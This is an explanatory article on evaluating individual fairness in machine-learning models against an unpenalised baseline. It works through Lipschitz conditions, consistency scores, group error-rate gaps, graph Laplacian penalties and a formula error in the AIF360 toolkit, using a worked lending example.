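# Measuring individual fairness against a baseline model, and whether the gains reach group error rates

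## Individual fairness, group error rates and the baseline model

Individual fairness requires a machine-learning model to give similar predictions to people who are similar for the task at hand. Group fairness, the other main family of definitions, compares how often the model approves people in different groups, such as men and women, or how often it makes errors about them. Researchers have built many methods that push a model towards individual fairness, and anyone who uses one has to measure its effects afterwards.

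A lender might use a model that reads an applicant's income, debts and repayment history and returns a score, the estimated probability that the applicant will repay. The lender approves everyone who scores at least 0.5. A reviewer notices that two applicants with nearly the same finances scored 0.62 and 0.48, so only the first gets the loan. The lender's engineers retrain the model with a fairness penalty, an extra term in the training objective that discourages such differences between similar applicants. An evaluator then has to compare this mitigated model with the baseline model, which was trained without the penalty, and determine what changed for similar applicants and for the groups they belong to.

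### The Lipschitz condition

Dwork, Hardt and colleagues (2011), in *Fairness Through Awareness*, gave individual fairness its standard formal definition. In the form that most later papers use, it reads:

D(f(x), f(x′)) ≤ L · d(x, x′) for every pair of people x and x′

Here f(x) is the model's output for person x. The function d measures how different two people are for the purpose in question, and D measures how different their outputs are. The Lipschitz constant L is a positive number that sets the largest difference in output allowed for a given difference between people. When the output is a single score, D is usually the absolute difference.

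Suppose the distance between the two applicants is 0.05. With L = 1, their scores may differ by at most 0.05, so the actual difference of 0.14 violates the condition. With L = 3, the limit is 0.15 and the same scores satisfy it. The original definition has no L, so d alone determines how much scores may differ; *Individual Fairness in Pipelines* (2020) calls the looser version a "natural Lipschitz relaxation". Under either version, a claim that a model satisfies the condition means little until the evaluator knows d and L. Even without a fairness penalty, ordinary logistic regression always satisfies the condition for Euclidean distance between its inputs, with L equal to a quarter of the length of its weight vector.

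The metric d is harder to choose. Dwork and colleagues wanted a task-specific metric that would ideally capture who is truly similar to whom, or otherwise be society's best approximation, public and open to revision. They acknowledged that obtaining one is among the most challenging parts of their framework. *Post-processing for Individual Fairness* (Petersen, Yurochkin and colleagues, 2021) allows a simpler input, a human annotator's judgement about which people the model should treat alike. Another common method compares a person with an altered copy who differs only in a sensitive attribute. *Trade-offs Between Individual and Group Fairness in Machine Learning* (Benítez-Peña, Kolic and colleagues, 2026) describes this as a special case of the Lipschitz definition. A *similar pair* is either two people or a person and an altered copy, provided the evaluator has decided that both deserve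 the same treatment.

A model that gave every applicant a score of 0.5 would satisfy the condition for any d and any L. Dwork and colleagues therefore posed fairness as an optimisation problem in which the goal is to find the most useful classifier that meets the condition. An evaluator who measures individual fairness but not accuracy can give a good rating to a model that no longer distinguishes between people.

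### Scores and decisions

In the original framework, a classifier assigns each person a probability distribution over outcomes and then draws the outcome at random. An applicant with a score of 0.62 would have a 62% chance of getting the loan. Lenders instead apply a cut-off to the score, so similar applicants can get opposite decisions even when their scores are close.

Suppose the mitigated model gives the two applicants scores of 0.51 and 0.48. The difference is now 0.03, within the limit of 0.05 for L = 1. But the cut-off still falls between them, so their decisions are 1 and 0, the largest possible difference. Wu, Chen and Liu (2022), in *Metric-Fair Classifier Derandomization*, proved that if features vary continuously, any fixed rule that approves some people and refuses others must give different decisions to some pair who are almost identical, whatever the value of L. They also showed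 that the problem can be avoided by drawing one cut-off at random between 0 and 1 and applying it to everybody. The two applicants then get different decisions only if the cut-off lands between their scores, which has a probability of 0.03, so the condition holds on average over the draw. However, the total number of approvals also varies with the draw, which a bank is unlikely to accept.

Comparing only decisions can also hide differences in scores. If applicants with scores of 0.55 and 0.95 both get loans, a check on decisions alone would record them as treated alike. Atif and Giudici (2026), in *A Rank Graduation metric for Algorithmic fairness*, point out that credit scores matter before any final decision because they may influence pricing and manual review. A result about individual fairness can therefore depend on whether the evaluator compared scores or decisions, and any report of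 the result has to state which.

### Error rates in two groups

Suppose the lender tests the baseline model on 200 past borrowers, 100 from each of two groups, and already knows which of them repaid. A positive prediction means the model would approve the loan.

| | Group A | Group B | Both groups |
|---|---|---|---|
| Repaid, model approves | 48 | 26 | 74 |
| Repaid, model refuses | 12 | 14 | 26 |
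| Defaulted, model approves | 12 | 12 | 24 |
| Defaulted, model refuses | 28 | 48 | 76 |
| False positive rate | 12/40 = 30% | 12/60 = 20% | 24/100 = 24% |
| False negative rate | 12/60 = 20% | 14/40 = 35% | 26/100 = 26% |
| Selection rate | 60/100 = 60% | 38/100 = 38% | 98/200 = 49% |

The *false positive rate* (FPR) is the share of actual negatives, here the defaulters, whom the model approves. The *false negative rate* (FNR) is the share of actual positives, here the people who repaid, whom the model refuses. The *selection rate* is the share of all applicants whom the model approves. A *group gap* is the difference in an error rate between two groups. This model has an FPR gap of 10 percentage points and an FNR gap of 15 percentage points. It refuses creditworthy people in group B nearly twice as often as those in group A.

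A false positive affects people differently depending on the task. In lending, a false positive is a loan that the applicant will fail to repay. In criminal justice data, a positive usually means a prediction that the defendant will reoffend, so a false positive is the error that harms the defendant.

The table is also limited to people who were granted a loan. Atif and Giudici note that repayment outcomes for rejected applicants are typically missing from the data, so error rates measured on past borrowers may not carry over to all applicants. They also stress that these rates depend on the cut-off as well as the model. Moving the cut-off from 0.5 to 0.6 can change the gaps even if every score stays the same.

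Hardt, Price and Srebro (2016), in *Equality of Opportunity in Supervised Learning*, proposed the criterion called *equalised odds*: among people with the same true outcome, the prediction must not depend on the group. For yes-or-no predictions this amounts to

P(approve | group A, outcome y) = P(approve | group B, outcome y), for y = repaid and for y = defaulted

The equation for defaulters makes the two FPRs equal. The equation for people who repaid makes the true positive rates equal, and therefore the FNRs too, since the true positive rate is one minus the FNR. The lender's baseline model fails both. Some summaries combine the two differences into one number, which can hide violations. Benítez-Peña and colleagues write equalised odds as the average of the two signed differences in approval probability, so a model with a difference of +10 points among defaulters and −10 among people who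 repaid would score zero despite violating both equations. Reporting the two differences separately avoids this problem.

Demographic parity is a different criterion, which requires equal selection rates. In the table, 60 people in group A repaid and 40 in group B, so a model that made no mistakes would have selection rates of 60% and 40%. It would satisfy equalised odds but miss demographic parity by 20 percentage points. Hardt and colleagues gave this as a reason to prefer their criterion, equalised odds, which a perfect predictor always satisfies.

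Hardt and colleagues observe that if scores satisfy equalised odds, so does every decision rule that applies a single threshold to them. The Lipschitz condition lacks this property, so thresholding scores that satisfy it can produce decisions that violate it.

The error rate for the whole population can fall while the gap between groups grows, so it is not evidence about groups. Suppose that, among people who repaid, the lender's mitigated model refuses 6 of the 60 in group A and 18 of the 40 in group B. The overall FNR has fallen from 26% to 24%, but the FNR is now 10% in group A and 45% in group B, so the gap has grown from 15 points to 35.

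Published results don't always show whether gains in individual fairness reach group error rates. *Individual Fairness Through Reweighting and Tuning* (Djiberou Mahamadou, Goetz and Altman, 2024) used German Credit, a standard dataset of 1,000 people, to compare plain logistic regression with two models trained under a fairness penalty. The false negative rate (FNR) rose from 0.518 to 0.763 in one penalised model and 0.743 in the other, which means they refused around three quarters of the creditworthy applicants, where the plain model had refused about half. The false positive rate (FPR) fell from 0.13 to about 0.05 in both. The paper reports these rates only for all applicants together, not separately for men and women or for young and old, so they can't show whether any gap between groups grew or shrank.

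### The graph Laplacian regulariser

The penalty in that experiment was a *graph Laplacian regulariser*, the intervention an evaluator is most likely to encounter. It treats people as points in a network and links those who are similar, more strongly the more similar they are. The penalty grows when linked people receive different scores. Petersen and colleagues illustrate it with an advertisement for a Python programming job. A biased model shows the advertisement to Charlie and Dave but not to Alice, who has the same qualifications as Charlie. Because Alice and Charlie are strongly linked, this difference adds a large penalty, and the easiest way to reduce it is to show Alice the advertisement as well.

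In symbols, the penalty is

fᵀLf = ½ Σᵢⱼ Kᵢⱼ (fᵢ − fⱼ)²

where f is the list of everyone's scores and Kᵢⱼ is the strength of the link between persons i and j. The L in this formula is a matrix, the graph Laplacian, and has nothing to do with the Lipschitz constant. To build it, one puts each person's total link strength on the diagonal of a matrix and subtracts K. The factor of ½ is there because the sum counts every pair twice. Petersen and colleagues let Kᵢⱼ shrink exponentially with the square of the distance between two people and set it to zero beyond a chosen limit.

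Suppose a third applicant has much weaker finances, a score of 0.20, and a link of strength 0.1 to each of the first two applicants, whose link to each other has strength 0.9. The first two, with scores of 0.62 and 0.48, add 0.9 × 0.14², or about 0.018, to the penalty. The first and third add about the same amount, 0.1 × 0.42², because their link is nine times weaker but their score difference is three times as large, and the difference is squared. After retraining moves the first two scores to 0.51 and 0.48, that pair adds less than 0.001.

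Training then minimises the ordinary prediction loss plus λ times the penalty, where λ is a weight the engineers choose. At λ = 0 the penalty vanishes. As λ grows, the scores of linked people move closer together, and if the links connect everybody, a very large λ pushes everyone towards the same score. Comparing λ across papers is risky. Djiberou Mahamadou and colleagues, for instance, define the penalty as half of fᵀLf but then mistakenly write out the full sum above, which is twice as large.

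The penalty is looser than the Lipschitz condition, which sets a limit for every pair. It applies only to the sum over pairs, which can be low even when a few pairs are treated badly. Its advantage is that it mostly avoids restricting dissimilar people. Petersen and colleagues attribute the sharp loss of accuracy under the full condition to its restrictions on dissimilar people, and they showed that the Laplacian penalty enforces a local version that restricts only people who are close together. In *SaGIF*, a paper on graph neural networks, which make predictions about the members of a network, Zhu, Li and colleagues (2025) summarise the existing methods as variations on this objective. In *Individual Fairness via Local Predictive Consistency*, Zhao and Ng (2026) instead penalise the distance between each person's score and the weighted average of their neighbours' scores.

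The formula includes neither the true outcomes nor the groups, so group membership can matter only indirectly, through who has links to whom. Any change the penalty makes to the gaps in FPR and FNR is therefore a side effect, and an evaluator has to measure it.

### Why the mitigated model's score is not enough

One test of individual fairness switches the recorded sex of every applicant, runs the model again and measures the share of decisions that stay the same. A high score for a mitigated model doesn't by itself show that the penalty helped, because a model without the penalty may score nearly as high. On German Credit, Djiberou Mahamadou and colleagues got 0.958 and 0.963 from their two penalised models, and 0.940 from plain logistic regression with no fairness penalty. Only the second penalised model differed from the plain one by a statistically significant margin.

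High baselines like this are unsurprising. The decision about a person flips only if their score crosses the cut-off, and most people's scores may be well away from it. A smooth model also gives similar people similar scores, even when it isn't trained to.

The penalty can still produce a real gain. On COMPAS, a dataset about reoffending among criminal defendants, Zhao and Ng measured how well each person's predicted class agreed with those of their nearest neighbours. Agreement was 0.88 without the penalty and rose to 0.99 as they strengthened it, which removed most of the disagreement. A reader could not tell from the final figures alone, 0.96 on German Credit and 0.99 on COMPAS, that the penalty had raised agreement far more on COMPAS.

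To tell whether the penalty raised individual fairness, the lender's evaluator needs the baseline model's score on the same test. The cleanest baseline is an *unregularised twin*, a model trained in exactly the same way but with λ set to zero. The normalised fairness gain introduced by Djiberou Mahamadou and colleagues is based on this kind of difference between a model's score and its baseline's. Even a clear gain would not show that group error rates had improved, since a model can be highly consistent among neighbours and still, as Zhao and Ng warn, produce systematic disparities between demographic groups. The evaluator therefore also needs to check whether the gaps in FPR and FNR between the groups shrank.

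## Scoring how consistently one model treats similar people

An evaluator needs a consistency score for both the mitigated model and its baseline to compare them. To compute these scores, the evaluator chooses which people count as similar and how to turn the differences between their predictions into a single number. Evaluators who choose differently can reach opposite conclusions about the same model.

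### Choosing similar pairs

The quickest method is to change a sensitive attribute, such as recorded sex, and compare the model's outputs for each applicant and their altered copy. This gives every applicant a comparison without requiring a measure of distance between applicants. Zhao and Ng ran one such test on race and gender and another on spousal status. Researchers similarly test language models by swapping words in a text.

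The method is weak because the copy differs only in the swapped field. A model that never receives sex as an input must give both versions the same prediction, so it gets a perfect score even if it relies on occupation or working hours, which can reveal a person's sex. The altered record may also describe an impossible person, such as a man listed as a wife in another field.

The alternative is to compare real people. For each applicant, the evaluator finds the k others with the closest features, where k is often five. This method is popular partly because it needs no expert input. Maity (2026) points out in *A Geometric Theory of Robust Fairness Audits* that the task-specific metric Dwork and colleagues assumed is rarely available.

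Distance between raw features is a crude measure of similarity. If the data record income in dollars and credit history in years, a $1,000 difference in income counts fifty times as much as a twenty-year difference in credit history. Rescaling the features fixes this, but then each counts about equally, even if it has nothing to do with repaying a loan. Features that reveal group membership cause another problem. If most women in the data work in a few occupations, their nearest neighbours will be mostly women, and a model that scores them all too low will look consistent because few of the comparisons are between women and men.

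A person's nearest neighbours may also be very unlike them, because everyone gets k neighbours, even an applicant whose finances resemble nobody else's. A similarity graph like the one behind the graph Laplacian regulariser avoids these forced comparisons by linking only people within a cut-off distance. Zhao and Ng call the cut-off τ and give each link a weight of exp(−γd²), where d is the distance between the two people. But someone has to choose τ, and a small value leaves many people without links, while a large one links people who have little in common.

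Their settings can make "similar" a loose category. In the main experiments τ is 5 and γ is 0.001, which puts every weight between 0.975 and 1, so all linked people count about equally. On Adult, census data that researchers use to predict whether someone earns more than $50,000, a τ of 5 falls between the cut-offs that link 5% and 10% of all training pairs. If the same holds in the test set of about 9,300 people, the average person there has between 460 and 930 similar people.

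Evaluators can also learn the distance from data. In *Learning Fair Representations*, Zemel, Wu and colleagues (2013) learned a weight for each feature, with separate weights for the protected group and everyone else. They reasoned that the same quality can mean different things in different communities. High grades in economics might predict success at university in one community, while excellence in sports might predict it in another.

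Zhao and Ng instead computed the average features of each sensitive group, found the directions in which those averages differ, and removed these directions before measuring distance. A woman in a mostly female occupation should then get more men as neighbours. But the procedure removes relevant differences between the groups as well as stand-ins for sex. If one group has more debt on average, removing that direction can make a heavily indebted applicant look similar to one with few debts.

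Asking people which applicants deserve the same treatment comes closest to the definition of a similar pair. But it is slow, and Fleisher (2021), in *What's Fair about Individual Fairness?*, warns that similarity metrics learned this way may encode human implicit bias. Many researchers use a simpler measure instead. Pérez-Peralta, Benítez-Peña and Lillo (2026), in *On the use of graph models to achieve individual and group fairness*, write that choosing a distance requires deep knowledge of the use case, but they use Euclidean distance for simplicity. They apply the same distance to every model so that the results are comparable.

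### Five scores

In the formulas below, n is the number of people, f(xᵢ) is the model's score for person i and ŷᵢ is the resulting decision, 1 or 0.

*Nearest-neighbour consistency*, which goes back to Zemel and colleagues, compares each person's prediction with the average among their k nearest neighbours Nₖ(i):

1 − (1/n) Σᵢ | f(xᵢ) − (1/k) Σ_{j in Nₖ(i)} f(xⱼ) |

A value of 1 means that everyone's score matches their neighbourhood average. If the evaluator uses decisions instead of scores, each person's term is the share of neighbours who got the opposite decision.

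*Attribute-swap consistency* is the share of people whose decision stays the same when the evaluator replaces their record xᵢ with the altered copy xᵢ′:

(1/n) Σᵢ 1[ŷ(xᵢ) = ŷ(xᵢ′)]

The bracket 1[…] equals 1 if the statement inside it is true and 0 otherwise.

The *largest Lipschitz ratio* looks for the worst pair:

max |f(xᵢ) − f(xⱼ)| / d(xᵢ, xⱼ), over all pairs with different features

The largest ratio of the difference between two people's predictions to the distance between those people equals the smallest constant L for which the model satisfies the Lipschitz condition on this group. Because one odd pair can determine that value, Pérez-Peralta and colleagues use the 0.99 quantile instead, which 99% of the ratios don't exceed. The quantile is more stable, but it can leave out the pairs that matter most, those of very similar people. A group of 1,000 people has 499,500 pairs, so the quantile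 leaves out the 5,000 or so with the highest ratios. If each person has five nearest neighbours, the group has at most 5,000 pairs of nearest neighbours. In principle, a model could treat nearly everyone very differently from the people closest to them and still score well.

The *mean absolute difference over linked pairs* needs a similarity graph. With E as the set of linked pairs, it is

(1/|E|) Σ_{(i,j) in E} |f(xᵢ) − f(xⱼ)|

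Zero is the best value. This average counts each person once per link, so it leaves out anyone with no links.

The *violation rate* counts people instead of pairs. Zhao and Ng define a residual, the gap between a person's score and the weighted average score in their neighbourhood, and report the share of people whose gap exceeds a tolerance ε:

rᵢ = f(xᵢ) − Σⱼ Pᵢⱼ f(xⱼ)

VR(ε) = (1/n) Σᵢ 1[|rᵢ| > ε]

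Here Pᵢⱼ is the weight of the link between i and j divided by the total weight of all of i's links. Zhao and Ng also link each person to themselves, so the average is defined even for someone with no other links.

All five scores require similar pairs, unlike the generalised entropy index, which measures how unevenly a model spreads benefits over a whole population.

### The scores on seven applicants

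The lender's evaluator can try these scores on seven applicants. A single index describes each applicant's finances, to keep the arithmetic short, and the distance between two applicants is the difference between their indices. The graph links applicants who are at most 0.5 apart, and every link has the same weight. The cut-off for approval is still 0.5.

| Applicant | Financial index | Score | Decision | Score with sex swapped |
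|---|---|---|---|---|
| Adam | 1.0 | 0.48 | refuse | 0.46 |
| Bea | 1.2 | 0.49 | refuse | 0.51 |
| Cleo | 1.3 | 0.51 | approve | 0.53 |
| Dan | 3.0 | 0.60 | approve | 0.58 |
| Eva | 3.1 | 0.75 | approve | 0.77 |
| Finn | 3.3 | 0.90 | approve | 0.89 |
| Gita | 6.0 | 0.20 | refuse | 0.21 |

With k = 2, Adam, Bea and Cleo are each other's nearest neighbours, and so are Dan, Eva and Finn. Gita's nearest neighbours are Finn and Eva, although both are far away. The graph links the people within each of these two groups of three and connects Gita to no one.

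| Measure | Result | Least consistent |
|---|---|---|
| Attribute-swap consistency | 6/7 = 0.86 | Bea |
| Nearest-neighbour consistency, decisions | 4/7 = 0.57 | Cleo and Gita |
| Nearest-neighbour consistency, scores | 0.84 | Gita |
| Largest Lipschitz ratio | 0.15/0.1 = 1.5 | Dan and Eva |
| Mean absolute difference over linked pairs | 0.66/6 = 0.11 | Dan and Finn |
| Violation rate at ε = 0.1 | 2/7 = 29% | Dan and Finn |

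Cleo's decision differs from those of both her neighbours, but her score is within 0.03 of theirs. Dan's and Finn's scores are 0.30 apart, but a check on decisions misses this because both get the loan. Eva's score differs by 0.15 from each of her neighbours' scores, but her gap from the neighbourhood average is zero because one neighbour scores lower and the other higher.

Gita has the strongest finances and the lowest score. Nearest-neighbour consistency rates her as badly treated because it compares her with two people who aren't much like her. In the graph, she isn't connected to anyone, so her gap is zero. Neither result shows whether the model is right about her.

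Suppose the lender retrains the model, and the scores for Adam, Bea and Cleo change to 0.20, 0.30 and 0.45 while the others stay the same. All three now get the same decision, so nearest-neighbour consistency on decisions rises from 0.57 to 0.86. Their scores have moved apart, so the mean absolute difference over linked pairs worsens from 0.11 to 0.18. The largest Lipschitz ratio stays at 1.5. An evaluator using only one of these measures could report an improvement, a deterioration or no change.

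The Lipschitz ratio also depends on the units of distance. Pérez-Peralta and colleagues count a model as individually fair if the ratio is at most 1, and this model does not meet that threshold. If the lender had spread the same index over twice as many points, every distance would double and the ratio would fall from 1.5 to 0.75, so the model would pass with the same predictions.

### What the average hides

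Nearest-neighbour consistency is a mean over people, so two very different models can both score 0.80 on decisions with k = 5. In one, every person gets the same decision as four of their five neighbours. In the other, 80% of people get the same decision as all five neighbours, and 20% get the same decision as none of them.

Waller, Rodrigues and Cocarascu made this objection in *Beyond Consistency* (2025). According to Pérez-Peralta and colleagues, they worried that averaging can obscure individual fairness and that the score is sensitive to the choice of distance. They start from a value for each person, cᵢ, the share of the k neighbours with the same predicted class. They then add two summaries, which Zhao and Ng restate with a threshold δ:

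Proportional Consistency Score: PCS = (1/n) Σᵢ 1[cᵢ ≥ δ]

Balanced Conditioned Consistency: BCC = (1/n) Σᵢ cᵢ · 1[cᵢ ≥ δ]

PCS is the share of people who agree with enough of their neighbours. BCC is the ordinary mean, except that anyone below the threshold counts as zero. With δ = 0.5, PCS is 1 for the model in which everyone agrees with four neighbours and 0.8 for the other. BCC is 0.8 for both, because the people below the threshold in the second model already had a value of zero. BCC is more useful when some people agree with a few of their neighbours but fewer than half.

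Five of the seven applicants receive the same decision as at least half their neighbours, so PCS is 0.71. Neither summary identifies the other two, so the evaluator has to keep the individual values to see who falls below the threshold. If those applicants come mainly from one group, the inconsistency could also affect the gaps in error rates.

### Neighbourhood averages and pairwise differences

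Zhao and Ng's residual also gives a value for each person, but it uses scores instead of decisions. They proved that if every linked pair satisfies the pairwise Lipschitz condition with constant c, then nobody's gap from their neighbourhood average exceeds c·τ. This is because a person's gap is a weighted average of the differences between their score and their neighbours' scores, and each difference is at most c·τ in size.

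Probability scores lie between 0 and 1, so the gap between two scores can't exceed 1 even without this guarantee. With the cut-off of 5 from the main experiments, the guarantee therefore adds information only if c is below 0.2.

The converse doesn't hold, because differences in opposite directions cancel, as Eva's did. Zhao and Ng give an extreme case, in which a person scores 0.5 and their two neighbours score 0 and 1. The gap is zero, although each neighbour is 0.5 away. With neighbours at 0.2 and 0.9, the gap is 0.05 and the average difference is 0.35. They present the residual as a deliberate relaxation, meant to find people whose predictions are out of line with their neighbourhood as a whole. They also measured the mean absolute difference over linked pairs, to check that cancellation didn't explain their results.

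The table shows results on two datasets as the weight λ of a penalty on squared residuals rises from zero to 500, the highest value tried. The consistency figures compare the decision for each person with the decisions for five neighbours. AUC, a standard measure of accuracy, is the probability that the model scores a randomly chosen positive case above a randomly chosen negative one, so guessing gives 0.5.

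| | Adult, λ = 0 | Adult, λ = 500 | COMPAS, λ = 0 | COMPAS, λ = 500 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mean nearest-neighbour consistency | 0.8929 | 0.9473 | 0.8797 | 0.9904 |
| PCS, δ = 0.5 | 0.914 | 0.956 | 0.904 | 0.993 |
| Mean gap from neighbourhood average | 0.0748 | 0.0139 | 0.1002 | 0.0002 |
| Mean absolute difference over linked pairs | 0.262 | 0.197 | 0.280 | 0.089 |
| AUC | 0.877 | 0.874 | 0.674 | 0.618 |

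Every consistency measure improved, including those the penalty didn't target, which is good evidence that the penalty made predictions more alike among similar people. The size of the improvement depends on the measure. On Adult, the mean gap fell by 81%, but the mean difference between linked people fell by only 25%. On COMPAS, the reductions were 99.8% and 68%. The penalty works directly on the gap, so it looks most successful by that measure. The mean difference between linked people is more useful for judging how differently the model still treats them.

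AUC barely changed on Adult, but on COMPAS its already small margin over random guessing shrank by about a third.

The measures agreed much less about which people the model treats inconsistently. Zhao and Ng ranked everyone in the test set by the size of their gap, and again by the share of neighbours with a different predicted class. They computed the rank correlation, which is 1 when two rankings are identical and close to 0 when they are unrelated. For the models without a penalty, using five neighbours, the correlation was between 0.26 and 0.29 on Adult and about −0.04 on COMPAS. It did not exceed 0.36 on Adult or 0.22 on COMPAS at any penalty strength or neighbourhood size.

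The two measures will sometimes disagree because one uses scores and the other uses decisions. One person in Adult had a score of 0.9999 and the same predicted class as all five neighbours, which is perfect consistency by Waller and colleagues' measure, but that person's gap was among the largest 0.3% in the test set. This is possible because neighbours can all be above the cut-off and still have much lower scores.

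Another person in Adult had a score of 0.0383, a different predicted class from all five neighbours, and one of the smallest gaps in the test set. Zhao and Ng attribute this type of disagreement to similar scores that fall on opposite sides of the cut-off. That can't be the explanation here if the cut-off was 0.5, because all five neighbours would have scored above 0.5, far from 0.0383. The two measures must then have compared this person with different people. The graph may have linked this person to many others with low scores, or to nobody, which would give a gap of zero.

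This is a serious limitation for someone who wants to review individual cases, because two reasonable measures would select largely different people. The problem remains even if the model's overall scores improve on both measures.

### Useless models with perfect scores

A model that gives everyone the same score always satisfies the Lipschitz condition and gets the best possible result on all five measures. Fleisher used one such model, which rejects everyone, as a counterexample to the idea that treating similar people similarly is enough for fairness. In another of his examples, a model raises everyone's score by the same fixed amount. The differences between people's scores stay the same, so the measures that use those differences don't change, although many more people may now get a loan.

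Räz (2023), in *Gerrymandering Individual Fairness*, showed that a model can reverse the order of the scores and still satisfy the condition. If the lender replaces every score f with 1 − f, the difference between any two applicants' scores stays the same size. Dan and Finn would get 0.40 and 0.10 instead of 0.60 and 0.90, still 0.30 apart, and the applicants most likely to repay would rank last. Räz also found that the requirement becomes very weak when the feature space is large. The Lipschitz condition allows large score differences between people who are far apart, and it has no effect on a pair once the allowed difference reaches 1, because scores can't differ by more than that.

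These examples are artificial, but a strong penalty can push a real model partway towards the first. An agreement of 0.99 among neighbours on COMPAS could mean that the model draws a clean boundary between defendants, or that it puts almost everyone in the same class. An evaluator can distinguish these cases using the selection rate, but not using AUC, which depends only on the order of the scores. Evaluators should therefore report accuracy and selection rate with any consistency score.

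### People without neighbours, and neighbours who change

Gita's gap of zero had nothing to do with fair treatment, and the same thing happens in real data. At Zhao and Ng's main cut-off, 1.5% of people in the Adult test set and 0.3% in COMPAS had no links. In WHAS, a dataset of 481 people used to predict mortality, the share was 25% or 27%, depending on the type of model. The violation rate counts all of these unlinked people as consistent.

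Zhao and Ng therefore report the share of people with at least one link and define a second violation rate for these people alone. Since nobody without links can exceed the tolerance, the second rate is the first divided by that share. If 30% of people in the WHAS test set exceeded the tolerance and 75% had links, the rate among those with links would be 40%.

The consistency score also depends on the number of neighbours, k. On COMPAS, the same predictions from the model without a penalty had a mean consistency of 0.880 with five neighbours, 0.847 with ten and 0.830 with fifteen. That drop of 0.05 is nearly as large as the improvement that the strongest penalty produced on Adult. Some decline is expected because larger neighbourhoods include people who are less similar, but it makes scores from papers that use different values of k hard to compare.

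Changing the distance cut-off has a similar effect. When Zhao and Ng raised it on Adult so that the graph linked 25% of training pairs instead of 5%, the mean gap rose from 0.152 to 0.223. They trained a separate model with each graph, so the models weren't identical, but AUC hardly changed. Adding people to the test set or removing them can also change someone's neighbourhood, and therefore their gap, even if their own score stays the same.

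How two models compare can depend on the tolerance, so reporting only one tolerance can hide a difference between them. Zhao and Ng compared a graph Laplacian regulariser with SenSeI, another method for training individually fair models. They chose the strength of the regulariser so that the two would have similar violation rates on Adult at ε = 0.005, and the rates were 18% and 19%. At ε = 0.001, the regulariser had a rate of 34% and SenSeI had a rate of 48%.

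Small errors in the data can change who a person's neighbours are. Maity studied when this can happen if the model's predictions stay fixed. A person's margin is the distance to their closest non-neighbour minus the distance to their furthest neighbour. If nobody's features shift by more than ε, where ε now stands for a distance, the distance between any two people changes by at most 2ε. The furthest neighbour can move away by that much while the closest non-neighbour moves nearer by the same amount, so the margin shrinks by at most 4ε. Anyone whose margin exceeds 4ε therefore keeps the same neighbours.

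In the lender's table, Adam's neighbours are at most 0.3 away and the next person, Dan, is 2.0 away. Adam's margin is 1.7, so he keeps his neighbours if every index shifts by less than 0.425. Gita's neighbours are 2.7 and 2.9 away, and Dan is 3.0 away. Her margin is 0.1, so she is guaranteed to keep her neighbours only if every index shifts by less than 0.025. Dan would replace Eva if her index fell and his rose by slightly more than 0.05 each. People with the least suitable neighbours can therefore also be the most likely to have them change when indices shift slightly.

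Maity proved that a person's score changes at most in proportion to the number of neighbours replaced. With five neighbours, replacing one can move that score by no more than 0.2. To check how much such replacements affect the results, an evaluator can add small random errors to the features, recompute the neighbourhoods several times without changing the predictions, and report how much the model's score varies. If it varies by as much as the difference between the mitigated model and the baseline, that difference is weak evidence of a gain.

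### A formula that penalises approving everyone

The software can introduce errors of its own. AIF360, a widely used open-source toolkit for measuring fairness, includes a function for nearest-neighbour consistency. Its documentation for version 0.3.0 gives this formula:

1 − (1/(n·k)) Σᵢ | ŷᵢ − Σ_{j in Nₖ(i)} ŷⱼ |

The inner sum adds up the neighbours' decisions without dividing by k, so two models that each treat everyone alike can get different scores. Suppose k is 5. If a model approves everyone, each person contributes |1 − 5| = 4, which becomes 0.8 after dividing by k, and the score is 0.2. If a model refuses everyone, each person contributes |0 − 0| = 0 and the score is 1. The formula can also miss inconsistent treatment, because an approved person with one approved neighbour and four refused ones contributes |1 − 1| = 0.

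The mistake predates the toolkit. Zemel and colleagues, whom the AIF360 documentation cites, used the same formula in the 2013 paper that introduced the score. The toolkit's maintainers had corrected it by version 0.4.0. The formula in the later documentation divides the inner sum by k, so a model that approves everyone scores 1.

The mistake could have affected results only if the code contained it too. In AIF360 version 0.2.3, the faulty formula appeared only in the function's description. The code took the mean of the neighbours' labels, so a model that approved everyone would have scored 1. An evaluator can check version 0.3.0, or any other, by running the function with k = 5 on a column of ones. The result will be 1 if the code divides correctly and 0.2 if it doesn't.

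The code in version 0.2.3 has a different quirk, which this test doesn't reveal. It looks for each person's neighbours in a set that includes that person, so unless the data contain exact duplicates, everyone is their own nearest neighbour. With k = 5, each person is compared with four other people and themselves, which shrinks every gap by a fifth. If people's predictions differ from those of 15% of their four real neighbours on average, the code reports a consistency of 0.88 instead of 0.85. If everyone's prediction differed from those of all their real neighbours, the model would score 0.2 instead of 0.

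Another toolkit, fairdo, calculates its consistency score differently. It retrieves one extra neighbour and drops the first, which removes the person from their own neighbourhood. It also averages the absolute differences between the person and each neighbour, instead of comparing the person with the neighbours' average. These two calculations give the same result for decisions but not for scores. Eva's inconsistency would be 0.15 by fairdo's method and zero by the corrected AIF360 formula.

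The AIF360 code also scores whatever labels the dataset contains. If an evaluator loads the lender's test data and forgets to replace the recorded outcomes with the model's predictions, the code will return a plausible score. That score will measure how similar the repayment outcomes of similar borrowers were, and it will be identical for the mitigated model and the baseline.

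## Subtracting the baseline: the normalised fairness gain score

In 2024 Djiberou Mahamadou and colleagues proposed a measure of individual fairness relative to a baseline model. Among pairs of similar people whose true outcomes differ, it finds the share who get the same prediction, then subtracts the corresponding share for a model trained without the penalty. Subtracting a baseline is a good idea and works with any consistency score. The share they chose is harder to defend because it usually rises when a model makes more mistakes.

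### Four kinds of pair

Suppose the seven applicants in the earlier example are past borrowers, and Adam and Eva defaulted while the other five repaid. The similarity graph links six pairs of them. In each pair, the true outcomes can be the same or different, and so can the model's decisions, which gives four combinations.

| True outcomes | Decisions | Verdict in the paper | Linked pairs |
|---|---|---|---|
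| Same | Same | Fair, but no gain | Dan and Finn |
| Same | Different | Unfair | Bea and Cleo |
| Different | Same | Fairness gain | Adam and Bea, Dan and Eva, Eva and Finn |
| Different | Different | Unfair | Adam and Cleo |

Dan and Finn both repaid and both got the loan. This satisfies individual fairness, but Djiberou Mahamadou and colleagues don't attribute it to the intervention, because the two have the same true class and the same predicted class. They credit the intervention only when two people's true outcomes differ but their predictions agree, as with Dan and Eva.

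This reasoning is strongest when the labels record earlier human decisions. If a loan officer once approved one applicant and refused another with the same finances, a model that approves both corrects that inconsistency. But the labels in German Credit, the dataset in their experiment, record loan outcomes. UCI Machine Learning Repository's *South German Credit* (2019), a corrected version of the data, describes the label as whether the borrower complied with the credit contract. A model that approves both Dan and Eva treats them alike, but it also approves a loan that went bad.

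The choice is still defensible, but only for people who really are similar. If nothing in their records distinguished Dan from Eva when they applied, no fair model could have separated them, and one mistake was unavoidable.

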